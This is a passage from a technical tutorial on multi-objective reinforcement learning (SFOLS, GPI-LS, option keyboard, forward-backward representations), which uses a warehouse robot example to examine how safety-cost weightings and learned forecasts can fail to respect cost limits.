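The estimate in step 4 comes from a linear program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves quickly. For each weighting $\mathbf{w}'$ that SFOLS has already solved, it knows the best possible score $v_{\mathbf{w}'}$. No policy can exceed these scores, so the score at a new corner $\mathbf{w}$ can be at most

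$$\bar{v}_{\mathbf{w}} = \max_{\psi}\ \psi \cdot \mathbf{w} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \psi \cdot \mathbf{w}' \le v_{\mathbf{w}'} \text{ for every solved } \mathbf{w}'$$

The bound is optimistic because the program searches over all vectors $\psi$ that satisfy the constraints, including many that no real policy could achieve. The priority of a corner is the bound minus the best stored score. Priorities affect only the order of training, because SFOLS eventually tries every corner that stays in the queue. A designer can also stop early, once no priority exceeds a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, and get an $\epsilon$-coverage set, in which the best stored policy is never more than $\epsilon$ below the optimum.

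### The robot's coverage set

If Fast, Middle, Cautious and Idle are the only ways the robot can behave, and the designer starts with none of them, SFOLS needs five training runs.

| Run | Safety weight λ | Best stored score | Optimistic bound | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (deliveries only) | – | – | Fast, new |
| 2 | infinite (exposure only) | – | – | Idle, new |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0 | 10 | Cautious, new, scores 3.75 |
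| 4 | 5/7 | 4.29 | 6.43 | Fast and Cautious tie at 4.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.75 | Cautious and Idle tie at 0 |

The first two runs give Fast and Idle. Their lines cross where $10 - 8\lambda = 0$, at $\lambda = 1.25$. The linear program's only constraints are that no policy makes more than 10 deliveries and none has less than zero exposure, so its bound is the value of a hypothetical robot that makes 10 deliveries with zero exposure. Training at $\lambda = 1.25$ finds Cautious.

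Adding Cautious creates two new corners, one with Fast at $\lambda = 5/7$ and one with Idle at $\lambda = 5$. SFOLS compares priorities on weights that sum to one, so it divides each possible gain by $1+\lambda$. The gain of 2.14 at 5/7 becomes 1.25 and the gain of 3.75 at 5 becomes 0.63, so SFOLS processes the corner at 5/7 first. Neither corner produces a new policy. The queue is then empty, and the coverage set consists of Fast, Cautious and Idle.

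SFOLS never finds Middle because no weighting makes it the best policy. Middle comes closest at $\lambda = 5/7$, where it scores 4.14 and two of the other policies score 4.29. All four policies are on the Pareto frontier, so switching between them to gain on one feature means losing on the other. The omission of Middle matters if someone sets a cost limit of 4.

### What the set guarantees

With a complete coverage set, GPI is optimal for every allowed weighting without further training (Alegre and colleagues, Theorem 3.2). This is because a complete set contains an optimal policy for any weighting the user picks, and GPI always does at least as well as the best stored policy.

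Theorem 3.5 covers incomplete sets. Suppose each stored policy is optimal for the weighting it was trained on and the set is an $\epsilon_1$-coverage set. Find the allowed weighting that lies farthest from all the trained ones, and let $D$ be its distance to the nearest of them. Then at every allowed weighting, GPI falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\min\Big\{\epsilon_1,\ \frac{2\,\phi_{\max}\,D}{1-\gamma}\Big\}$$

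The first term holds because GPI never does worse than set-max selection. The second comes from applying Barreto and colleagues' earlier bound to that farthest weighting.

For the robot, the first term is far more useful. After two runs, the set of Fast and Idle has its largest shortfall at $\lambda = 1.25$, where it is 3.75, or 1.67 on weights that sum to one. The second term is about 141 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\phi_{\max} = 1$, because the weighting farthest from both extremes, $(0.5, 0.5)$, is 0.71 away from each. A designer doesn't know the true shortfall during training, but the linear program gives an upper bound on it. After the third run, that bound is 1.25 on weights that sum to one, although the set is already complete.

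Both theorems assume non-negative weights. Alegre and colleagues say that this loses no generality, because multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But multiplying by a positive number can't change a weight's sign, so this argument doesn't cover negative weights. If a user enters a safety weight of −1, the robot earns points for exposure, and Fast scores best among the stored policies, at 18. A policy that parked the robot in forklift traffic and collected 30 units of exposure would score 30, but SFOLS never trained such a policy. For safety, this gap does little harm as long as the system rejects negative weights. For a feature such as speed, which some users want and others want to avoid, the designer can enter it twice, once with each sign, which adds one more feature.

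Entering exposure as a positive number is a more dangerous mistake, because every allowed weighting then either rewards exposure or ignores it. SFOLS would still build a complete set of policies, but none would be trained to avoid exposure.

### Experiments with SFOLS

In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test for multi-objective learning, a submarine on a 10 × 11 grid looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. The more valuable treasures take longer to reach. The coverage set has ten policies, one for each treasure. Alegre and colleagues trained each policy for 100,000 steps and measured scores on 64 weightings over 30 random seeds. From the third iteration on, GPI over the three stored policies reproduced all ten optimal behaviors. Set-max selection did not do so until the thirteenth iteration, when SFOLS had stored the complete set.

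In the Four Room environment, the agent collects three kinds of object on a larger grid. For the first five iterations, a competing algorithm designed for the worst-case weighting built a better set than SFOLS, but it then stopped improving while SFOLS continued to improve. On Reacher, the robot arm with four targets, neural networks estimated the successor features. SFOLS solved the problem after five iterations, and the competing methods were still slightly behind after three times as many. The experimenters then changed the arm's task at random every 10,000 steps. With no training on the new tasks, the SFOLS policies, combined by GPI, always scored at least as well as those of the other methods.

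For an agent that users will re-weight, the average and worst shortfalls over the permitted weightings measure coverage better than the often-reported hypervolume, which is the volume of outcomes that a set of policies dominates. A set of varied but mediocre policies can have a large hypervolume. In the Reacher results, the rival algorithm had the larger hypervolume for the first six iterations, yet SFOLS went on to score higher across the weightings.

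These experiments involve at most four features. Both the number of corner weights and the number of policies in the set can grow exponentially with the number of features, so a designer who lists twenty separate harms will probably not be able to run the algorithm to completion.

### When training falls short of the optimum

SFOLS assumes that each training run achieves the best possible score at its weighting. Suppose the robot's run at $\lambda = 1.25$ ends too early and returns Middle, which scores 2 there, instead of Cautious. Middle and Idle then form a corner at $\lambda = 1.75$. The linear program gives an "optimistic" bound of 2 at that corner, which is too low because Cautious would score 3.25. A designer who relied on this bound to stop early would have a false guarantee.

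Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, address this weakness with an algorithm called GPI-LS. It also trains at corner weights, but it ranks them by a different quantity:

$$v_{\mathbf{w}}^{\text{GPI}} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} v_{\mathbf{w}}^\pi$$

This is the score of GPI over the stored policies $\Pi$, minus the score of the best single policy in $\Pi$. The ranking therefore uses a gain that the agent can certainly get by using GPI, whereas SFOLS ranks corners by a gain that may not exist.

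Each run in GPI-LS starts from the best stored policy for the chosen corner. If the run ends before meeting its stopping criterion, GPI-LS stores the partly trained policy and keeps the corner on the list so a later run can return to it. It also deletes policies that are no longer the best at any weighting. GPI-LS ends with a complete coverage set after a finite number of iterations if training finds optimal policies, and it ends with an $\epsilon$-coverage set if training only gets within $\epsilon$ of the optimum. SFOLS has a similar guarantee for near-optimal training but, unlike GPI-LS, needs every intermediate policy to be near-optimal.

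The experimenters repeated Deep Sea Treasure with only 4,000 training steps per iteration, a twenty-fifth of the number SFOLS had in 2022. SFOLS stored poor policies, ranked the remaining corners wrongly and ended with a suboptimal set of policies. GPI-LS quickly brought the largest shortfall close to zero. A third method, which trained on randomly chosen weightings, varied widely between runs and had worse final results than GPI-LS.

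A second algorithm, GPI-PD, did better still. It learns a model of the environment and trains on simulated steps. The paper proves that a policy is optimal for its weighting if and only if GPI over the whole set can't raise its action values anywhere, so GPI-PD gives priority to the steps where GPI would most improve on the current policy.

The word "anywhere" matters in this theorem because the ranking formula compares scores only from the starting states. A zero doesn't prove that no improvement is possible at that corner, because GPI may lack the right policies to combine. GPI-LS therefore has to train there before the set can be considered complete. The ranking is a good way to allocate a small training budget, but unlike the linear program, it doesn't bound how much users could still lose.

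### Preparing for the worst weighting

The SFOLS experiments compared SFOLS with an algorithm from Zahavy and colleagues, which raises the lowest score a user could get instead of seeking an optimal policy for every weighting. It first finds the worst weighting, $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$, where the best stored policy scores lowest. This is a convex problem, so solving it takes little compute compared with training. The algorithm then trains a policy for $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$, adds it to the set and finds the new worst weighting. It stops when the new policy scores no higher at $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ than the stored ones. Zahavy and colleagues proved that each added policy raises the worst-case score, and that when the algorithm stops, no single further policy could raise it.

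The weights can point in any direction, with a length of at most one, so the guarantee includes reversed safety weights. But the guaranteed minimum can be very low. Suppose exactly one of $d$ features equals 1 at each step and the rest are zero. Every policy's successor features then sum to one, because they are scaled by $1-\gamma$. The weighting with $-1/\sqrt{d}$ in each entry therefore gives every policy a score of $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and no set of policies can have a better worst case. In a grid world with five features, the algorithm reached this limit.

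The algorithm also needed fewer policies than two simpler methods to reach the same average score, although it doesn't aim for this. One simpler method trained policies for each feature in turn, and the other trained them for random weightings. Over 500 random weightings in the grid world, the algorithm needed two policies to reach an average score of 0.07, while the simpler methods each needed four. For an average of 0.1, it needed four, while they needed seven and nine.

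For an agent with a safety cost, however, optimizing for the worst case can favor a policy that does nothing. In the robot example with non-negative weights, Idle scores 0 at every weighting, and no policy can score above 0 when exposure has all the weight. A set that contains only Idle therefore has the best possible worst case, even though the robot never makes a delivery. Something similar happened in Deep Sea Treasure, where the algorithm learned nothing more once it had solved the weighting with the lowest optimal score. SFOLS avoids this by looking for the weighting where the set falls furthest short of the optimum. At $\lambda = 1.25$, for example, Idle still scores 0, but that is 3.75 points below Cautious.

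Zahavy and colleagues also proved that, to save memory, a designer can delete any policy that is not tied for best at the worst weighting without lowering the worst-case score. Deleting such a policy can still lower scores at other weightings, so the designer should first check whether it is needed for the weightings users usually choose.

### The option keyboard

GPI scores actions with the user's weighting in every state. The option keyboard, which Barreto and co-workers introduced in 2019, lets the scoring weights change from state to state. A learned rule $\omega$, called the meta-policy, looks at the state $s$ and the user's weighting $\mathbf{w}$ and supplies the weights for scoring the next action:

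$$\pi(s, \mathbf{w}) = \arg\max_a\ \max_{\pi_i}\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \omega(s, \mathbf{w})$$

If $\omega$ always returns $\mathbf{w}$, this is ordinary GPI. *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (Carvalho, Saraiva and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a task that fixed weights can't express, in which an agent should avoid an object at some moments and approach it at others.

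The junction from the earlier example shows how the keyboard can improve on GPI. At $\lambda = 1$, GPI sends the robot into the main corridor, because Fast's forecast for the corridor scores 3 and Cautious's forecast for the side aisle scores 2.5. Each forecast assumes that the robot will follow a single stored policy from then on, so neither includes any benefit from entering the aisle and switching policies later. The meta-policy can score the junction with a safety weight of 3, which gives the corridor 1 point and the aisle 1.5, so the robot takes the aisle. The meta-policy is still trained to maximize the user's score at $\lambda = 1$.

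Because the keyboard can combine policies in more ways, it may need fewer of them. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, OKB, that builds a suitable set. OKB starts with one policy, trained for example with equal weights on all features, and trains the meta-policy at the corner weights. It then checks each corner for an action that would score higher than the one the trained keyboard takes. If one exists, the stored policies can't reproduce the optimal behavior, so OKB trains a new policy for one such corner and repeats the process.

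OKB never returns a set larger than a convex coverage set, and the keyboard is optimal for every allowed weighting. The proof assumes that training finds an optimal policy for each weighting, and an optimal meta-policy whenever one exists. How much smaller the set is depends on the environment. If the optimal policies for different weightings follow entirely separate corridors, the keyboard can't build one from the others and needs as many policies as the coverage set.

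The experiments used neural networks and compared OKB with SFOLS over 15 seeds. Both had the same number of interactions with the environment at each iteration, but OKB had to spend half of its interactions on the meta-policy. In Minecart, where a cart mines two ores and tries to save fuel, OKB was close to optimal with two or three stored policies. It also did better than SFOLS in a highway driving simulation. In a third test, a robot arm moved a block toward two, four, six or eight targets, with one feature per target. OKB's lead over SFOLS grew with the number of features. A version of OKB that chose its weightings at random also came closer to the full algorithm as features were added, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the keyboard itself.

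The keyboard can also perform some tasks that no fixed weighting describes, such as collecting every item of one kind before any of another. Alegre and colleagues proved that it can perform such a task whenever the task's optimal policy only switches between policies in the coverage set. They also gave an example with state-dependent weights that no keyboard can solve.

Designers of safety-critical agents should be careful with the meta-policy for two reasons. First, its weights can be negative in some states even when the user's weights aren't. The robot might briefly score exposure as a benefit because doing so happens to select a useful action, so the internal weights are not a reliable record of the safety trade-off. Second, the best meta-policy does at least as well as GPI, but a badly trained one can do worse, because the GPI theorem applies only when the user's own weights score the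 actions. The optimality proof doesn't cover a keyboard trained as it was in the experiments, because the experimenters stopped training the meta-policy after five rounds per iteration, before the full procedure had finished, and checked for missing actions only on a sample of recorded steps.

Carvalho and colleagues' version learns its features and task descriptions from data and works from images in a 3D environment, but its rule for combining policies must be retrained on each new task. OKB's meta-policy takes the weighting as an input, so a user can change the weighting without further training.

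### Choosing a method when one objective is a safety cost

With one safety cost and only a few features, SFOLS is a sensible default because its linear program bounds how much score a user can lose. The designer can shrink the problem by restricting the safety weight $\lambda$, for example to values from 0 to 2. The argument about convex curves works on any interval, so SFOLS can start at 0 and 2 instead of the two extremes. It trains Fast and Cautious, checks their corner at 5/7 and stops after three runs. If the lowest permitted weight is above zero, SFOLS also avoids a training run in which exposure has no penalty.

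SFOLS measures its tolerance for stopping early on weights that sum to one, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows a loss of $0.1(1+\lambda)$ in the robot's usual score. At $\lambda = 9$, that loss equals one delivery, or about 0.11 units of exposure. Before accepting a tolerance, the designer should convert it into deliveries and exposure at each end of the permitted range of $\lambda$.

GPI-LS is the safer choice if training runs are short or unreliable, because one bad run doesn't permanently mark a corner as solved. The keyboard is attractive when there are too many features for a full coverage set, but the designer then has to measure the exposure of the combined behavior directly, as with any GPI policy. The worst-case algorithm suits a designer who can store only a few policies and doesn't know what weights to expect, as long as a separate check confirms that the agent still does its job.

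With a complete coverage set, set-max selection and GPI both reach the optimal score, but set-max selection has the advantage of following a single stored policy, whose expected exposure the operator can look up in advance. At a corner weight, the designer should break ties in favor of the policy with lower exposure. For example, Fast and Cautious score the same at $\lambda = 5/7$, but Fast has eight times the exposure.

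Some harms should have a penalty that no user can turn off. The highway simulation that Alegre and colleagues used does this by subtracting 10 from all three features when the car crashes. Because the weights sum to one, a crash lowers the score by 10 points under every allowed weighting. The warehouse designer could treat collisions the same way, but the forecast of deliveries would then include collision penalties. Even then, a policy that collides once but makes 11 more deliveries would score higher at $\lambda = 0$.

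## Training one model for all weightings

A designer with many separate harms to cover may never finish a coverage set, but can instead train one network that takes the weighting as an input. When the operator enters a safety weight, the network outputs a policy for it and predicts what that policy will collect. This method lacks the bound on lost score that a coverage set provides, so the designer has to rely on the network's estimates at weightings that training may never have sampled.

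### Universal successor features

Diana Borsa and co-workers introduced the first such model in 2019. A single network $\psi(s,a,\mathbf{z})$ predicts the successor features of a whole family of policies, and the vector $\mathbf{z}$ selects one of them. Each policy takes the action that scores highest under its own vector:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{z}}(s) = \arg\max_a\ \psi(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{z}$$

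The training algorithm draws random vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and applies the usual temporal-difference update for each. After training, an operator with weighting $\mathbf{w}$ sets $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{w}$. If the network is exact for every $\mathbf{z}$ and the reward is $\phi \cdot \mathbf{w}$, the resulting policy is optimal.

The vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ can differ. The product $\psi(s,a,\mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathbf{w}$ scores the policy for $\mathbf{z}$ under the weighting $\mathbf{w}$, so the agent can also apply GPI over a list of vectors, as Nikulski and colleagues describe. At a safety weight of 1, for example, the robot could compare its forecasts for policies trained at 0.5, 1 and 3. The operator can change this list at any time without training another policy.

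A single network can be inaccurate near corner weights, such as $\lambda = 5/7$, where the robot's best policy changes from Fast to Cautious. The exact forecast jumps there from (10, 8) to (5, 1), but neural networks usually produce smooth functions, so near the jump the network may predict the midpoint, (7.5, 4.5). At $\lambda = 5/7$ the midpoint gives the correct score for both policies, 4.29, but the wrong exposure for both. An operator with an exposure limit of 5 would accept the predicted 4.5, and the robot might then have an exposure of 8.

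Value estimates can also be poor at weightings far from those in training. In 2022 Jaekyeom Kim, Seohong Park and Gunhee Kim proposed Constrained GPI to address this. It uses the values of the training tasks to calculate upper and lower bounds on the best value for a new task, then keeps the network's estimates within those bounds. The method constrains only these estimates and sets no limit on the cost that a policy may incur.

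### Forward-backward representations

Universal successor features need a feature vector from some other source. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, learn their own features. They start from the successor measure, which extends Dayan's table of discounted visits from states to state-action pairs. For $n$ pairs, the successor measure is an $n \times n$ matrix $M$ with a row for each starting pair and a column for each pair the agent may visit later. If the vector $R$ lists the reward for every pair, the action values are $Q = MR$.

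The method writes this matrix as a product of two smaller ones:

$$M^{\mathbf{z}} = F_{\mathbf{z}}^\top B$$

Both $F_{\mathbf{z}}$ and $B$ have $d$ rows and $n$ columns. The forward matrix $F_{\mathbf{z}}$ depends on the policy, while all policies share the backward matrix $B$. For 1,000 state-action pairs, $M$ has a million entries per policy. With $d = 50$, $F_{\mathbf{z}}$ and $B$ have 50,000 each. The action values become

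$$Q^{\mathbf{z}} = M^{\mathbf{z}}R = F_{\mathbf{z}}^\top B R = F_{\mathbf{z}}^\top \mathbf{z}_R, \qquad \mathbf{z}_R = BR$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}_R$ is the reward embedding, which compresses the whole reward function into $d$ numbers. As before, each policy is greedy for its own vector:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{z}}(s) = \arg\max_a\ F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top \mathbf{z}$$

If the factorization and the greedy rule both hold exactly for every $\mathbf{z}$, the policy $\pi_{BR}$ is optimal for any bounded reward $R$. When $\mathbf{z} = BR$, the product $F_{\mathbf{z}}^\top \mathbf{z}$ is the policy's true action value for $R$, and the policy takes the action that maximizes this value. Policy improvement therefore cannot raise the policy's value, so the policy is optimal.

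The algorithm takes a recorded step and separately draws another recorded state $s'$. It adjusts $F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top B(s')$ toward the discounted visits to $s'$ that it predicts from the next state, plus one visit if the next state is $s'$. In large environments, the designer cannot list the reward for every state and instead estimates the embedding as an average over recorded states, $\mathbf{z}_r = \mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$.

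Touati and colleagues show that such a model contains universal successor features, because $F$ gives the successor features of $\phi = \mathbb{E}[BB^\top]^{-1}B$. The embedding $\mathbf{z}_r$ equals the weights from a least-squares fit of the reward to these features. With a finite $d$, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of $B$. Learned features therefore have the same basic limit as hand-made ones, although the designer can increase $d$ without devising new features.

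### Adding a safety cost

Averages are linear, so the embedding of a combined objective is a combination of embeddings:

$$\mathbf{z}_{r - \lambda c} = \mathbf{z}_r - \lambda\,\mathbf{z}_c$$

The designer computes $\mathbf{z}_r$ and $\mathbf{z}_c$ once. When the operator picks a safety weight, one subtraction gives the vector $\mathbf{z}$ that selects the policy. To forecast that policy's reward and cost separately, the designer keeps $\mathbf{z}$ as the input to $F$ and multiplies the output by each embedding in turn:

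$$Q_r^{\pi_{\mathbf{z}}}(s,a) = F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top \mathbf{z}_r, \qquad Q_c^{\pi_{\mathbf{z}}}(s,a) = F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top \mathbf{z}_c$$

At $\lambda = 1$, an exact model of the robot would select Cautious. Averaged over the starting states, the two products would be 5 deliveries and 1 unit of exposure. Universal successor features work the same way. They take $\mathbf{w}_r - \lambda\mathbf{w}_c$ as input, and multiplying their output by $\mathbf{w}_c$ gives the cost.

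The cost embedding $\mathbf{z}_c$ should not be the policy input on its own, because $\pi_{\mathbf{z}_c}$ maximizes exposure and would send the robot looking for forklifts. The input $-\mathbf{z}_c$ gives the policy with the least exposure. Many implementations also rescale $\mathbf{z}$ to a fixed length. This is harmless for a standard policy, because doubling every reward doesn't change the best action, but halving $\mathbf{z}_c$ before the predicted cost is computed also halves that cost.

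The training loss affects how far the designer can trust these cost forecasts. The main forward-backward loss compares $F$ with $B$ at states drawn from all the data. This amounts to training $F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top\mathbf{z}'$ for every pair of vectors $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$, including the pair needed for cost, whereas the shortcut trains only the product $\psi \cdot \mathbf{z}$. Touati and colleagues added a second loss for the case $\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z}$, because the agent uses that product to choose its actions.

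### When an exact model can exist

The optimality theorem assumes an exact factorization. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) works out when one is possible. In a finite environment with $n$ state-action pairs, the matrix $M$ always has full rank $n$, but the product of two matrices with $d$ rows has rank at most $d$, so an exact factorization needs $d \geq n$. In a continuous environment it would need infinitely many dimensions, which no neural network can provide.

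They also prove that with too few dimensions, the error in the predicted optimal value is arbitrarily large for some rewards. A similar argument applies to costs. $B$ maps some cost functions to zero if $d < n$, and the model then predicts a total of zero for them under every policy. Multiplying such a cost by 100 makes the true total 100 times larger but leaves the prediction at zero. $B$ is unlikely to map all of an ordinary safety cost to zero, but the prediction omits any part that it does.

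Training is also difficult because $F$ determines the policies, while the policies determine the visits that $F$ should predict. Because of this circularity, the standard proof that repeated updates converge doesn't apply, and it isn't yet known whether the algorithm converges reliably. Zheng and colleagues tested it in an environment with three states and three actions, where they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the predicted visits was still about 0.04.

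Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, removes the circularity by predicting visits only for the policy that collected the data, $\beta$. It then trains a new policy to prefer actions with a high value of $F_\beta(s,a)^\top \mathbf{z}$. In the three-state environment, all the errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods on ten sets of simulated control tasks, using eight random seeds for most of them. The one-step method had a higher average than the standard one on eight of the ten sets, although several differences were smaller than the spread between seeds. Its largest gain was with a four-legged robot, where it scored 645 and the standard method scored 246. With a two-legged walker, it scored slightly lower than the standard method, at 379 against 400.

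The simplification has a serious drawback for an agent with a cost limit. The product $F_\beta(s,a)^\top\mathbf{z}_c$ forecasts the cost of taking one action and then returning to the old policy. If Middle collected the robot's data, the model can estimate Middle's 4 units of exposure, but not how much exposure the newly trained policy will incur. The designer has to learn a separate forecast for each new policy or measure its exposure directly.

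### Training where the operator will choose

A forward-backward model may use 50 dimensions, but the robot's possible vectors $\mathbf{z}_r - \lambda\mathbf{z}_c$ all lie on one straight line in that space. An algorithm that draws $\mathbf{z}$ at random from the whole space almost never trains near that line. Chen and colleagues suggest that this mismatch explains why the plain forward-backward method did poorly on multi-objective problems.

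Drawing vectors only from the exact embeddings also caused problems because they vary too little, especially early in training when $B$ is still inaccurate. Chen and colleagues therefore draw random weights for the objectives and estimate each embedding from a small batch of recorded steps, which spreads the vectors around the useful region. They also add a loss that fits $F^\top\mathbf{z}$ to the observed weighted rewards, but it too measures only the error in the total score.

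The tests covered six simulated walking and hopping tasks with two to five objectives, using 3 million steps and five seeds per task. The method's average score over random weightings was the best or close to the best on every task. In pairwise comparisons over 500 weightings, it beat each competing method, including SFOLS and GPI-LS, more than half the time. It also lost little performance when training used only equal weights and single-objective weightings, while two strong competitors declined noticeably.

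Another test resembles adding a cost after training. The experimenters trained a one-legged hopping robot with two objectives, then added others such as jump height and vertical speed. The agent adapted without retraining, which the plain forward-backward method could not do. But a hopping robot jumps whatever its objectives are, so its data contains many relevant steps. A new cost on states the robot has always avoided would be a harder test.

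Nikulski and colleagues showed another way a single model can go wrong. They trained agents in a 3 × 4 grid with four combinations of step penalty and chance of slipping, then tested them on 620 combinations. The baseline, a universal successor feature network, had no input for the chance of slipping, and its errors were smallest near the average of the training conditions. If a warehouse designer trained such a network on dry floors, where Cautious collects 1 unit of exposure, and wet floors, where it collects 3, the network might predict about 2 for both.

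Robust successor features, which take the dynamics as an input, cut the average error in action values from 0.131 to 0.063. A version trained with only one step penalty chose the optimal action in 91.3 percent of cases, more often than the baseline, but its average error in action values was 0.263, the largest of the four methods. An agent can therefore choose good actions even when its forecasts are very inaccurate, so testing its behavior doesn't validate its cost estimates.

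### Objectives that are not weighted sums

Forward-backward policies can miss the optimum when the objective isn't a weighted sum of state visits. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions, where the goal is to use both actions equally often and the best policy chooses at random. A model can satisfy both conditions of the optimality theorem with policies that always repeat the same action, all of which get the worst possible score. A random policy can also be best under a cost limit, because mixing a fast policy with a safe one may earn more reward than any single policy within the limit.

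The Soft FB method adds a bonus for random behavior during training. The length of $\mathbf{z}$ controls how random the actions are, from uniformly random at length 0 to almost deterministic near length 1. If training is exact, the family of policies includes every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability in each state. It therefore contains a policy as close as desired to the optimum of any differentiable function of the visits.

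The theorem doesn't provide a way to find that policy, so the agent has to search for it. In the experiments, it sampled 1,024 vectors, predicted the visits for each policy, calculated the objective and kept the best policy.

Two of the experiments included a constraint. In the first, the agent picked a point on a plane and stayed there. It had to spend as much of its time as possible near a goal, but less than 90 percent of it. A policy without randomness either stays at the goal all the time and breaks the cap, or never goes there. The standard method scored 0, on a scale where 1 is best. Soft FB also scored 0 when it predicted visits from $F^\top B$, but reached 0.65 when a separately trained generative model predicted them. That score comes from only three seeds and has a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.52.

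Much of the difference here came from the quality of the predictions. For Soft FB on this task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.40 with $F^\top B$ and 0.96 with the generative model.

In the second experiment, simulated robots had to move fast in one direction while spending some of their time moving backward. With the generative model, Soft FB and the standard method had overlapping confidence intervals in all four environments. In the maze, Soft FB scored 0.57 and the standard method scored 0.53.

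One experiment caps the reward itself and the other requires some backward motion, so neither tests a safety cost limit. The results also don't list constraint violations separately from the scores. The main experiments of Chen, Zheng, Nikulski and their colleagues don't set a cost limit either. These papers give good evidence that one model can find high-scoring policies for new weightings, but they don't show how reliably it would keep a cost within a limit.

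Randomness also has a safety drawback. Below length 1, a Soft FB policy gives every action, including driving in front of a forklift, some probability in every state. A designer who uses such a policy should limit the available actions or add a run-time controller.

### Recorded data with few unsafe steps

Many of these methods train on recorded data, and data from a carefully operated robot contains few unsafe steps. This first reduces the accuracy of the cost embedding $\mathbf{z}_c$. Suppose one recorded step in a thousand involves exposure, and the designer estimates $\mathbf{z}_c$ from 10,000 labelled steps. The sample will contain about 10 exposed steps, give or take 3, so the predicted cost of every policy could easily be off by a third. If the cost is given by a formula, the designer can remove this error by calculating the cost of every recorded step.

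The forecasts in $F$ are harder to repair. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) attributes the problem to actions missing from the data. During training, the policy picks the action with the highest predicted score, even if the data doesn't contain that action. Some of these predictions are too high by chance, so the policy selects them, and the update spreads the error to earlier states. In the paper's maze experiment, predicted values rose as the data was reduced in size and quality, while actual returns were low.

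The robot's score can be too high because the network underestimates exposure. If all the data comes from Cautious, the network has seen almost no trips through the main corridor. It may extrapolate from the quiet aisles and predict that the corridor allows many deliveries with no exposure. The robot would then prefer the corridor even at a high safety weight.

Conservative training lowers the scores of unrecorded actions. The first of two versions that Jeen and colleagues propose, VC-FB, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

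$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VC-FB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FB}} + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \mu}\big[F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top \mathbf{z}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top \mathbf{z}\big] - \mathcal{H}(\mu)\Big)$$

The distribution $\mu$ gives more probability to the actions that the model currently scores highest, and its entropy $\mathcal{H}(\mu)$ keeps it from concentrating on one action. The first term lowers the scores of those actions, and the second raises the scores of actions in the data $\mathcal{D}$. The algorithm applies the penalty across randomly drawn vectors $\mathbf{z}$ to cover many weightings at once. It adjusts the penalty's strength $\alpha$ during training because fixed values gave fragile results.

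Jeen and colleagues demonstrated the effect by deleting every leftward move from a set of maze data. The remaining moves were enough to reach two goals. VC-FB reached both, while the standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither. On small samples of 100,000 steps from standard benchmarks, both conservative versions did better overall than the standard method, and they did no worse on large, varied data.

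The second version, MC-FB, lowers the predicted visits to all future states after an unrecorded action, on the assumption that rewards are never negative. With a safety cost, fewer predicted visits can make a dangerous action look safer. Suppose a busy corridor actually adds 4 deliveries and 6 units of exposure, for a score of −2 at $\lambda = 1$. If MC-FB shrinks all predicted visits to a tenth, the forecast becomes 0.4 deliveries and 0.6 units of exposure, and the score rises to −0.2.

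If the exposure in each step is at most 1, the designer can avoid this by replacing the cost $c$ with the utility $1 - c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an unlimited horizon, the replacement adds 100 to every score at $\lambda = 1$. The corridor then scores 98, and shrinking the visits lowers its score to 9.8, as intended.

VC-FB doesn't have this problem with signs, but it doesn't guarantee a cautious cost estimate, because the network can lower a score by predicting fewer deliveries while still predicting no exposure. A designer who wants to compare the cost with a limit could add a similar penalty that raises $F(s,a,\mathbf{z})^\top\mathbf{z}_c$ for unrecorded actions. The forecast would then be deliberately pessimistic rather than accurate, so the designer would still need data from the corridor, gathered in a simulator or supervised trial runs, to learn how dangerous it is.

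## What a weighting guarantees about a cost limit

Even with exact forecasts, a safety weight may fail to select the best policy within a cost limit. Suppose the warehouse limits the robot's expected exposure to $b = 4$ per episode. Middle, with 7 deliveries and 4 units of exposure, is then the best of the robot's four policies, but it is the one SFOLS never found.

Middle never scores highest, because no safety weight $\lambda$ lets it match or beat both Fast and Cautious. It matches or beats Fast only when $7 - 4\lambda \ge 10 - 8\lambda$, which means $\lambda \ge 3/4$. It matches or beats Cautious only when $7 - 4\lambda \ge 5 - \lambda$, which means $\lambda \le 2/3$.

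| Safety weight λ | Fast | Middle | Cautious | Exposure of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **6** | 5 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 2/3 | **4.67** | 4.33 | 4.33 | 8 |
| 5/7 | **4.29** | 4.14 | **4.29** | 8 or 1 |
| 3/4 | 4 | 4 | **4.25** | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | **4** | 1 |

Because the exposure drops from 8 to 1 in a single step at $\lambda = 5/7$, an operator can't reach 4 by adjusting $\lambda$ more finely.

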